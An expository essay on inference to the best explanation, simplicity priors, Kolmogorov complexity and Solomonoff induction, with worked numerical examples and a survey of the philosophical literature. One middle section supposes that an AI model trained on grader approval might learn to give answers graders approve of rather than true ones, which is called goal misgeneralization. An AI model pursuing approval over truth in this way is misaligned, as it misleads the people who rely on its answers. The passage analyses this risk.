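# Simplicity Priors, Inference to the Best Explanation, and How Learned Values Generalize

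## What inference to the best explanation and simplicity priors are

Inference to the best explanation means believing a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. A doctor who traces a set of symptoms to one disease reasons this way. Two nineteenth-century astronomers did too when they attributed the odd orbit of Uranus to an eighth planet that nobody had yet seen. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Both ideas favour simplicity, which raises the question of whether universal induction is just an exact statement of inference to the best explanation.

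Opinion divides roughly four ways. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. If they are right, a separate theory of good explanation has little to add. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, accepts the theorems but doubts that they have much to do with simplicity. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* argues that explanatory priority, roughly which facts account for which, should constrain the probabilities a reasoner starts from. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, holds that finding explanations is a separate goal of science, which the search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace.

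The dispute has a practical side, because neural networks also lean toward simple solutions, and their training never covers every situation they will meet.

### Abduction

Suppose you know that Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and someone tells you that she has just seen them jogging together. You conclude that they have made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses this case to introduce a kind of inference that differs from both deduction and ordinary induction.

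You conclude that Tim and Harry have reconciled because that would explain their jogging together better than anything else you can think of. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. Unlike deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Tim and Harry might be former business partners who still have money matters to settle and have decided to get the conversation over with during their daily run. Abduction also differs from inference based on frequencies alone. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, you can infer from that figure alone that she probably speaks both. You have no such figure for how often estranged friends who jog together have reconciled.

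The boundary between abduction and induction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the sightings. That inference is abductive even though it starts from a count. Unlike a valid deduction, which stays valid whatever premises you add, an abductive inference can be weakened by new information. For example, learning about the unfinished business between Tim and Harry may undermine the case for a reconciliation.

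The word "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who mostly used it to mean something other than inference to the best explanation. In Peirce's schema, a person observes a surprising fact, C, notes that C would be a matter of course if some hypothesis A were true, and concludes that there is "reason to suspect" A. Peirce placed this reasoning at the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses, before they test them. The schema fits that stage imperfectly because, as Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958, A already appears in the second premise, so anyone using the schema must already have thought of A (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*).

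Peirce's schema is even less suited to choosing between hypotheses. Dellsén (2024) shows why in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, using the example of a burning object that goes out when placed in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier's theory, on which burning things combine with oxygen, makes this a matter of course. But so does the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. Peirce's schema therefore gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, even though they contradict each other.

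Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation" added the missing comparison between hypotheses. On Harman's account, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Dellsén points out that this comparison also rules out rivals made by joining an arbitrary claim to the evidence, such as "the object went out in the vacuum and Louise speaks Dutch." That statement entails the evidence, but it explains nothing, or at least explains the evidence less well than Lavoisier's hypothesis does. Most contemporary writers call this comparative inference "abduction."

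A well-known weakness of inference to the best explanation is that the reasoner compares only the hypotheses they have thought of, so the winner may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on the subject, replied that the best explanation must also be good enough. Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion, so that we infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates. Both replies need some account of what makes an explanation good.

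The usual account is a list. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, surveys the lists that philosophers have drawn up since the 1960s and finds that they overlap a good deal. The main explanatory virtues are these:

- Simplicity: the hypothesis needs few auxiliary assumptions or posits few entities. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and many philosophers prefer relativity because it does without the ether.
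- Scope: it applies to a wide range of phenomena.
- Unification: it brings facts of different kinds under one account, as Newton's theory of gravitation did for falling bodies and planets.
- Precision: it is definite about what produces the facts and by what laws.
- Causal mechanism: it describes a process that leads to the facts, preferably of a kind already familiar from elsewhere.
- Fit with background knowledge: it conflicts with little that people already have reason to believe. This one can mislead. Physicists resisted Einstein's light quanta for nearly twenty years because everyone knew that light was a wave.
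- Fruitfulness: it opens up new lines of research.

Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, gives a longer list, with at least twelve virtues in four classes. No list includes a procedure for weighing one virtue against another, and Thomas Kuhn, who listed five, thought that different scientists would weigh them differently. A deeper worry, which Lipton named after Voltaire, is that an explanation that would give great understanding if true may be no more likely to be true. Van Fraassen took that view, and counted simplicity and unification as reasons to use a theory rather than to believe it.

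### Bayes' rule and the problem of the prior

Probability theory offers a way to make "more likely" exact. Let E be the evidence and let H₁ and H₂ be two rival hypotheses. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is how many times as probable H₁ is as H₂ before the evidence comes in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if H₁ is true as it is if H₂ is true. Multiplying them gives the odds after the evidence comes in.

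Invented numbers can illustrate this for Tim and Harry. Suppose that one friendship in ten recovers from a row that bad, so the prior odds that they made up are 1 to 9. Suppose also that reconciled friends have a 20 per cent chance of jogging together in a given week, and estranged ones a 0.4 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and the odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 per cent that they made up. If their unfinished business raises the chance that they would jog together while estranged to 5 per cent, and changes nothing else, the ratio drops to 4 and the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The calculation reproduces how a good abductive conclusion can give way to new information, without using the concept of explanation.

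Likelihoods alone would not have been enough, though. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you come into the kitchen in the morning, find a dirty plate, breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. But a housemate might have staged the scene to make you believe that, and this hypothesis predicts what you see at least as well. You should still find the staging far-fetched, and since its likelihood is no lower, the difference must lie in the prior.

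Probability theory turns some probabilities into others but supplies none from scratch, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and mainstream Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the axioms. An old proposal is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities up. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. If every possible count of black balls is equally likely, then drawing 1,000 black balls has a probability of 1 in 1,001. If every possible sequence of draws is equally likely, the same outcome has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and almost all the probability falls on counts near 500.

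A simplicity prior assigns more probability to simpler hypotheses. This requires a measure of simplicity, which Solomonoff's theory provides.

### Program length

The measure is based on the length of descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers, one random and the other all nines. The second has a very short complete description ("one thousand 9s in a row"), while any complete description of the first is likely to be about as long as the number itself. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it is not a complete description because it fits a vast number of numbers.

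English is too loose a language for a definition, so the theory uses computer programs. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Fix one such machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\,\text{length}(p): U(p)=x\,\}$$

The thousand nines have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million nines need only about ten more bits, since only the number in the loop changes. A thousand random digits need a program of about 3,300 bits. Counting programs proves that most strings are like the random one. There are so few short programs that fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Exact lengths depend on the choice of U, which critics of the theory take seriously.

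Solomonoff's prior uses all the programs that fit the data, and not only the shortest. The probability of seeing a string that begins with x is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The star means that the program's output begins with x and may continue after it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that this makes the formula useful for prediction, because the continuation is what one wants to predict. The sum runs over minimal programs, which would no longer produce x if one cut bits off the end.

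Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and one of 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰, about a thousand times less often. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses will print something that starts with x. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights by treating all programs of some very large length as equally likely. A short program appears among them many times, once for every way of padding it with idle bits, so the preference for simplicity follows from an assumption of indifference.

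One can also apply the idea directly to hypotheses by giving each hypothesis h a prior probability of 2^(−K(h)). Every computable hypothesis then has a prior above zero, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, and simpler hypotheses have higher priors, in line with Ockham's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

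To predict the next symbol a after the string x, divide one probability by another:

$$M(a\mid x)=\frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose only three programs produce the string 0101010101. The first is 8 bits long and repeats "01" forever, so its next symbol is 0. The second is 14 bits long and prints "01" five times, then only ones. The third is 17 bits long and also continues with a 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights are in the ratio 512 to 8 to 1, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 512/521, or about 98 percent. The two longer programs keep a small share of the weight until the data contradict them.

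The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can compute it exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that no scientist or AI system could actually use the prior. Only approximations are possible. The theory's defenders value it as an ideal, and a strong theorem supports them. If some computable process generates the data, the total prediction error over an endless sequence stays below a limit proportional to the complexity of that process.

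### A rule with exceptions

Few real hypotheses fit their data perfectly, and simplicity then has to compete with accuracy. A two-part code shows the competition in miniature. The first part of the code states a hypothesis, and the second states whatever the hypothesis leaves unpredicted. Consider these 64 symbols:

`01010101 01110101 01010101 01010001 01010101 01010101 01011101 01010101`

Copying out a string of 64 binary digits takes 64 bits. Suppose the digits alternate except at positions 11, 30 and 53. A shorter description can first state the rule "alternate 0 and 1, 64 symbols in all", which we suppose takes 12 bits, and then list the exceptions. The second part uses 4 bits for the number of exceptions and 6 bits for each position, since each is a number from 1 to 64. The total is 12 + 4 + 18 = 34 bits, so the rule shortens the description even though it is wrong three times. With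 eight exceptions, the total would be 64 bits, the same as copying out the string.

Writing the three exceptions into the rule would lengthen the first part by at least as much as it shortened the second, because positions with no pattern take as many bits to state in the rule as in the list. If the exceptions had instead fallen at regular positions, 16, 32, 48 and 64, the plain rule with its list would have taken 12 + 4 + 24 = 40 bits. Adding the clause "but flip every sixteenth symbol" to the rule might add 10 bits and empty the list, for a total of 26. The more complicated hypothesis is then preferable, which seems right because the exceptions were evidently part of the pattern.

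If a hypothesis that takes n bits to state has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ, and m further bits for the data correspond to a likelihood of 2⁻ᵐ, then by Bayes' rule the hypothesis with the shortest total code is the most probable given the data. The alternating rule saves 30 bits on the first string, so it is about a billion times more probable than the hypothesis of no pattern.

The two-part code picks one hypothesis, while universal induction keeps them all and averages their predictions, so the results can differ. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* warns that compression can be a good way to identify a hypothesis without being a good way to predict. Someone who asks for the best explanation generally wants one hypothesis, so the two-part code is arguably closer to abduction.

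### Several goals, one set of training data

The goals a learner might acquire can also be treated as hypotheses. Suppose a company trains an AI assistant by rewarding answers that human graders approve of, and on every training question the graders happen to know the subject well and approve only of true answers. "Give true answers" and "give answers that graders approve of" then fit the training data equally well. In a two-part code, neither goal leaves any exceptions. In Bayes' terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds between the two goals remain the prior odds.

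The goals lead to different answers later, on a question where most graders share a mistaken belief. Such a question is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases in the training data. A trained system's value generalization is what it pursues or prefers in situations that its training did not settle. The system may still pursue the goal its makers intended, or it may competently pursue a different goal that matched the intended one only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

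When several goals fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind would not settle which one a learner acquires. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its leaning toward some hypotheses over others. Sterkenburg cites it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm needs such a bias, which serves it well in some circumstances and badly in others. If the bias is toward short programs, the outcome depends on which goal is shorter to write down. Which one is shorter is far from obvious, and may depend on whether the system has already built a better model of the world or of its graders. If the bias is toward good explanations of the training data, the learner may acquire a different goal.

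## The view that universal induction already contains inference to the best explanation

On this view, anyone who reasons by Solomonoff's formula already infers to the best explanation, because the formula gives high weight to hypotheses that explain the data well and low weight to those that explain it poorly. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of induction, including the Bayesian scheme that takes prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff's own claims were modest. He presented few rigorous results and was not certain that all four models were equivalent.

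Others made the bolder claims. Paul Vitányi and Ming Li wrote in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Solomonoff had invented a "perfect" theory of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the theory plays much the same role in inductive reasoning as classical logic does in deductive reasoning. Some admirers have proposed calling it "Solomonoff abduction". They argue that each program in the sum is a possible account of what produced the data, so weighing the programs against each other is already abduction and goes beyond extrapolating frequencies.

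One can make this case in detail by looking in the formula for each part of an abductive inference.

### From explanatory virtues to bits

A person who looks for the best explanation must first think of some candidates. Universal induction replaces this step with a list of all programs. Programs are finite strings of bits, so one can list them in order of length. Any hypothesis from which a computer could derive predictions appears somewhere on the list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the list includes essentially every hypothesis in science, since scientific models consist of precise rules, which a machine can follow.

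Likelihood stands for fit with the evidence, and it also rewards precision. Suppose an astronomer divides the sky into 1,024 equal patches. One theory implies only that there is a new planet somewhere in the sky, and another implies that it is in one of four particular patches. The planet then turns up in one of those four. Recording its location takes 10 bits under the vague theory and 2 under the definite one. That 8-bit difference multiplies the definite theory's odds against the vague one by 256. If the planet had turned up anywhere else, the definite theory would have been ruled out.

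Hypotheses with shorter programs count as simpler. This offers an explanation for why it seems far-fetched that a housemate staged the untidy kitchen, which the likelihoods did not explain. A program for the staged scene would have to specify what a midnight snack leaves behind, just as the program for a real snack does, and also specify a housemate who wants to deceive you. If that addition takes 20 bits, the staging starts out about a million times less probable than a real snack.

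The same measure penalises hypotheses tailored to the data. A hypothesis can account for complicated evidence by containing a copy of it, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the hypothesis is then at least as complex as the evidence. They give the example of ancient astronomers who kept the earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, circles that turn upon other circles, until the model matched the observations. Each epicycle would have made the program longer.

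Fit with background knowledge also has a counterpart in universal induction. Let y be everything the reasoner already knows. The conditional complexity K(h|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the hypothesis h when given y as an extra input. If h is built from familiar laws, the program can refer to the copy of those laws in y instead of spelling them out, so it is short. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a second method, putting y at the front of the data and predicting how the whole string continues. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory.

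Some virtues on the philosophers' lists fit the formula less well. A program resembles a mechanism in that it produces its output step by step, but philosophers dispute whether this is enough to make it a causal mechanism. The formula also has no separate term for fruitfulness.

### Two records and one cause

Unification and scope come from shared code. Suppose that once a second for 1,000 seconds, two observatories on different continents each note whether a flickering star is above or below a certain brightness. Each record is a string of 1,000 bits with no pattern, and the two records are identical.

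If two unrelated processes produced the records, a program for the data has to contain both records, which takes about 2,000 bits. If both records come from one star, the program can contain the 1,000 bits once, with an instruction to print them twice. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the total is 1,020. The common cause saves 980 bits, so it is more probable by a factor of 2⁹⁸⁰, a number with 296 digits. Even if the idea of a single star took another 100 bits to state, the common cause would still save 880 bits.

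If eight more observatories report the same record, describing ten separate causes would take about 10,000 bits, while describing the single star still takes little more than 1,000. A hypothesis with wide scope is short because one piece of code replaces many.

Real records would not match perfectly. If the second record differs from the first in 50 places, listing those places takes about 290 bits, and the total for the common cause rises to about 1,310. That still saves nearly 700 bits. The saving shrinks as disagreements become more frequent and disappears when the records agree only half the time, as two unrelated records would.

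Researchers have applied this idea to real data. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a measure of how unlike two objects are:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\max\{K(x\mid y),\,K(y\mid x)\}}{\max\{K(x),\,K(y)\}}$$

The measure is close to 0 when either object makes the other easy to describe, and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. Nobody can compute K exactly, so researchers approximate it with ordinary file compressors. With this method they reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA alone and built a tree of more than 50 languages. Related species and languages have common origins, so in these cases shared code was a good guide to a shared cause. But the measure gives the same value whichever object comes first, so by itself it cannot show which of two things produced the other.

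### Explanatory values as terms in Bayes' rule

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, come to a related conclusion from cognitive science. Experiments show that people judge explanations by many different standards, whereas a Bayesian judges them by a single quantity, the probability after the evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo reconcile the two by splitting the logarithm of that probability into parts. For an explanation h and facts x₁ to xₙ, which together make up x,

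$$\log P(h\mid x)=\underbrace{\sum_{i}\log P(x_i\mid h)}_{\text{descriptiveness}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid h)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}+\underbrace{\log P(h)}_{\text{prior}}+\text{constant}$$

Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact taken alone. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were independent. The prior covers theoretical values, such as simplicity, and whatever the context makes plausible. The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

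In the example of the two observatories, each record taken alone has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ whether there is one star or two unrelated sources, so descriptiveness is −2,000 bits on both hypotheses. If there is one star, the pair of records also has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so co-explanation is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits, compared with zero for unrelated sources. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's co-explanation is therefore the thousand bits that the shared code saved, before subtracting the length of the printing instruction.

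Wojtowicz and DeDeo also define versions of these values that do not depend on the data. Power is the descriptiveness we should expect if the explanation is true, and unification is the co-explanation we should expect. Power and unification together make up precision. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think power has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the world may be less predictable than a powerful theory implies. Bayes' rule does not require a prior that favours powerful theories. Such theories gain enough from the likelihood when their predictions come true.

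The choice of variables determines how much of an explanation's success counts as descriptiveness and how much as co-explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine a disease in which high temperature goes with low blood oxygen. If doctors recorded temperature minus oxygenation as a single quantity, the same explanation would have less co-explanation and more descriptiveness, but the sum of the two would not change. This helps the view that universal induction already contains inference to the best explanation. If only the sum is unaffected by the choice of variables, it is a better candidate than either virtue alone for measuring how well evidence supports an explanation.

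People seem to respond to the separate terms. In one experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, participants studied cases of a fictitious disease and then judged which of two new patients was more likely to have it. They took into account both whether each symptom was typical and whether the symptoms occurred in the combinations they had seen before. In Tania Lombrozo's experiments on alien diseases, participants' preferences were consistent with valuing descriptiveness and applying a fixed penalty to elaborate explanations. But people do not always weigh the terms correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lombrozo's participants sometimes grossly overrated the probability of the simpler explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat many failures of reasoning as imbalances of this kind. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may connect many facts, but only by positing an elaborate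 web of hidden plotters.

If explanatory virtues are already terms in Bayes' rule, a reasoner should not add a separate bonus for them. Van Fraassen argued that someone who did so would regard a set of bets as fair even though together they guarantee a loss. Not everyone finds this argument decisive. The encyclopedia cites work by Igor Douven in which rules with such a bonus gave the true hypothesis a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule did.

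Wojtowicz and DeDeo supply only half of what the view needs, because they don't settle on one measure of simplicity. They count any function that measures how straightforward an explanation is, and they expect the right choice to vary with context. Solomonoff's theory uses program length as the measure. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also warn that a black box may predict very well and yet scarcely count as an explanation, which makes it harder to equate a high total with a good explanation.

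### A limit on how far the mixture can fall behind

The argument so far relies on a resemblance between two ways of comparing hypotheses. Universal induction also has a guarantee about its predictions, which Sterkenburg proves in a few lines.

Start with a pool of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂ and so on, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence of outcomes. Give each hypothesis a prior weight wᵢ above zero, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The mixture is the weighted average

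$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)$$

We can compare the mixture with a single hypothesis by scoring their predictions with log loss. The log loss on an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it, measured in bits. A predictor that gives each side of a coin a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit on every toss. One that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.3 bits when it lands tails.

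The losses over a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the product of the predictor's probabilities. That product is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence x, so hypothesis i has total loss Lᵢ(x) = −log₂ μᵢ(x), and the mixture has total loss −log₂ ξ(x).

All the terms in the mixture are positive or zero, so their sum is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

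$$L_\xi(x)=-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\big(w_i\,\mu_i(x)\big)=L_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in the pool by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the weight is 2^(−K(h)), the limit is K(h) bits. For a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to state, the mixture's extra loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

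The inequality holds for every sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true and the future does not resemble the past. When the data contain the information needed to predict what comes next, a related theorem gives a much lower limit on future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. At the start, the limit is on the order of a million errors. After the image has appeared once, a very short program can copy it, so the limit on further errors becomes very small.

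The guarantee is limited in ways that matter for explanation. It is relative to the pool, so if every hypothesis in the pool predicts badly, the mixture may too. It also limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. As an odd consequence, Rathmanner and Hutter note that universal induction gives a zero a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny, because a program that breaks the pattern at the round number can be shorter. Sterkenburg adds that the mixture can fail to converge to the right predictions on a sequence even if some hypothesis in the pool does converge to them.

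Most importantly, the guarantee is about prediction, not about which hypothesis to believe. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, so they have the same loss on any data, and the inequality gives no reason to believe one over the other. Any preference must come from the prior. This would not trouble Rathmanner and Hutter, who value models only for the predictions and decisions they support, but a philosopher who wants to know whether there is an ether needs more than accurate predictions.

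### The bad lot

Van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" objection was that skill at ranking explanations does not help if the true one is missing. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, point out that the objection requires only that defenders of inference to the best explanation have given no reason to think the truth probably lies among the hypotheses under consideration. Van Fraassen does not have to show that it probably lies outside them.

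Peter Lipton suggested that one can cover every possibility by comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, uses an example from Jonathan Weisberg to show the problem with this. You come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A break-in would explain all of it. The claim that there was no break-in explains none of it, so the break-in is the better explanation, but almost any hypothesis would be better than its negation in the same way. Dellsén concludes that defenders of inference to the best explanation should change the rule instead of trying to refute the objection. Davey (2024) proposes such a change in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*. On Davey's version, you may infer the best explanation only when you have certain justified beliefs about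 all the easily available explanations, which usually means fairly late in an inquiry.

Universal induction answers the objection differently, because its pool already contains every computable hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. Each makes its own predictions, so there is no need for a vague "none of the above".

Suppose scientists have three theories that describe the data in 60, 63 and 65 bits, counting both the theory and whatever it leaves unpredicted. If these were the only possibilities, the first would have a probability of about 86 per cent. Now suppose that a program nobody has thought of describes the data in 50 bits. It has 1,024 times the weight of the scientists' best theory, so including it lowers that theory's probability to at most about 0.1 per cent. The theory is still the best of the three, but the calculation no longer supports believing it.

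This answer assumes that some computable hypothesis is true, or close enough. Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can evaluate the claim that nature is computable, and describes a fallback that does not need it. We can only use computable prediction methods. Because the inequality holds on every sequence, the mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as any method we could use, even in a world that no computer could simulate. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that we cannot prove that induction will succeed but may be able to prove that it succeeds if any method does.

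Van Fraassen's worry still partly applies. The mixture can fall behind a hypothesis by as much as that hypothesis's complexity, so if the true hypothesis is a billion bits long, the mixture could end up as much as a billion bits behind it. Putting every hypothesis in the pool ensures that the truth is included, but the truth may have too little weight to matter in the time we have.

### Who makes the list?

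One objection is that no one can consider every program. Thinking of a good hypothesis is often the hardest part of science, and it is what Peirce had in mind when he introduced the word "abduction". A theory that starts from a complete list of hypotheses seems to assume that someone has already done this work.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a practical reasoner can work with a small part of the list and extend it later. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not settle what prior to give a hypothesis that someone invents after seeing the evidence, or whether the old evidence should count in its favour. With a universal prior, the new hypothesis gets the weight 2^(−K(h)) that it would have had all along, and the old evidence counts as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start. Other hypotheses keep their priors, up to a common factor.

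On Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account, explanatory virtues are terms in Bayes' rule for an ideal reasoner, but they may also help people search for explanations. They distinguish generating explanations from choosing among them and from re-evaluating them in light of new data. They argue that simplicity and context allow people to reject whole classes of explanation without examining each one, which is necessary since no one can examine them all. An interest in descriptiveness leads people to look for cases that their current explanation gets wrong, and an interest in co-explanation leads them to look for connections between facts.

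These replies defend universal induction as a standard. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which is well defined although no one can search the whole tree of moves. The comparison is fair, but a reasoner who considers only a few theories does not get the same guarantee. With a pool of three theories, the inequality guarantees only that the mixture will do about as well as the best of them, even if all three are bad. The reasoner also has no general way to find out how bad they are, because no algorithm can establish in every case that a shorter program does not exist. Davey's justified beliefs about the available explanations would have to come from another source, such as the record of a field in which people have searched hard for alternatives and found none.

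### Does it have to explain the noise?

Another objection is that universal induction overfits. A program counts toward M(x) only if its output begins with exactly x. If x comes from a digital camera, the program must reproduce every random speck. People usually prefer a simple theory that fits the data approximately to a complicated one that fits perfectly, and they seem right, because fitting past noise perfectly doesn't help predict the future.

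The objection is wrong about what the extra bits do. Suppose a lamp blinks on and off in strict alternation, and a sensor misreads it at random 10 per cent of the time. After 1,000 readings, about 100 are wrong. One hypothesis is that the lamp alternates and the sensor errs 10 per cent of the time. Under this hypothesis, specifying the readings takes about 0.47 bits each, or 469 bits in all, and stating the error rate might take another 4. A rival hypothesis is that the lamp alternates, that the readings were wrong at exactly those 100 places, and that there will be no more errors. Listing those places takes at least about 465 bits, and stating how many errors there were and where they stop takes about 20 more. The rival therefore needs 485 bits against the first hypothesis's 473, which gives it about one four-thousandth of the weight. Memorising the noise takes about as many bits as treating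 it as random, and claiming that it has now ended takes more.

A sum over programs with fixed outputs can still represent randomness. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. If you give a weight of 60 per cent to the cat being behind the first door, your prediction has a probability of 0.6, even though neither of the two hypotheses you mixed involves chance. Similarly, many programs output the same past errors for the sensor but different future ones, and their average is close to a 10 per cent chance of error. Up to a constant factor, M(x) equals a mixture of all computable probabilistic hypotheses.

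Simplicity trades off against fit here, with one bit of program length offsetting one bit of fit. A theory that put the sensor's error rate at 20 per cent would need 0.52 bits per reading instead of 0.47. Over 1,000 readings that adds about 53 bits, so universal induction could favour the theory only if its program were more than 53 bits shorter.

The objection still has some force against the claim that universal induction delivers explanations. Scientists often want a theory they know is a simplification. In universal induction, such a theory appears only as part of a longer description that also covers its errors, and someone has to separate the theory from the rest. Vitányi and Li do this with a rule of Kolmogorov's. A hypothesis is a set of possible data strings, and the full description of the data consists of a description of the set plus a number that picks out the actual string.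 They choose the set with the shortest description from among those that make the full description as short as possible.

The string of 64 alternating symbols with three exceptions shows how this works. Exactly 41,664 strings depart from the alternation in three places, so a 16-bit number is enough to pick out the right one. The description of the set captures the pattern, while the number specifies where the accidental exceptions fall. One could instead choose a set containing only the actual string, but that would move the exceptions into the hypothesis without shortening the total description.

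Kolmogorov's rule is one way to separate pattern from accident, and people may have reasons to separate them differently. Vitányi and Li note that the relevant detail in a painting may be the scene, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on what interests the viewer.

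## The view that simplicity does little work in universal induction

Universal induction favours short programs, and its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its pool by at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this guarantee does not come from the preference for short programs, and that a preference for quite complicated hypotheses would have produced it too. If the guarantee did come from the preference for short programs, that would explain why simple hypotheses tend to be true. His case depends on what sort of object Solomonoff's predictor is, and an old proof shows that no computer could run it.

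### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no learning machine can both run on a computer and eventually learn every pattern that a computer can generate. His target was Rudolf Carnap's hope of defining once and for all how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam took such a definition to be a design for the cleverest possible learning machine, which would have to meet both conditions. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

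Suppose that p is a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. Build a sequence one symbol at a time. Before each step, run p on the sequence so far and write down the symbol to which p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie:

$$\text{choose } x_{t+1} \text{ so that } p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\dots x_t)\le \tfrac12$$

Since p is computable, so is this sequence. But p never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

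Laplace's rule illustrates the construction. After n symbols, k of them ones, the rule gives a further 1 the probability (k+1)/(n+2). This starts at 1/2, a tie, so the first symbol is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the next symbol is 1, the less probable one. The probability returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is 1. The resulting sequence, 01010101…, defeats Laplace's rule even though its pattern is obvious. Adding the hypothesis of alternation repairs the rule for this sequence, but the repaired rule is also a computable predictor, so the same construction produces a sequence that defeats it.

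This undermines an attractive defence of universal induction, which says that the mixture of all computable predictors does nearly as well as any method we could use. That mixture learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's proof it is not computable, and we could not use it. The obstacle is that we cannot compute a list of only the genuine predictors, since some programs that look like predictors never output their next probability, and no general test can identify them.

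### Letting the stuck programs in

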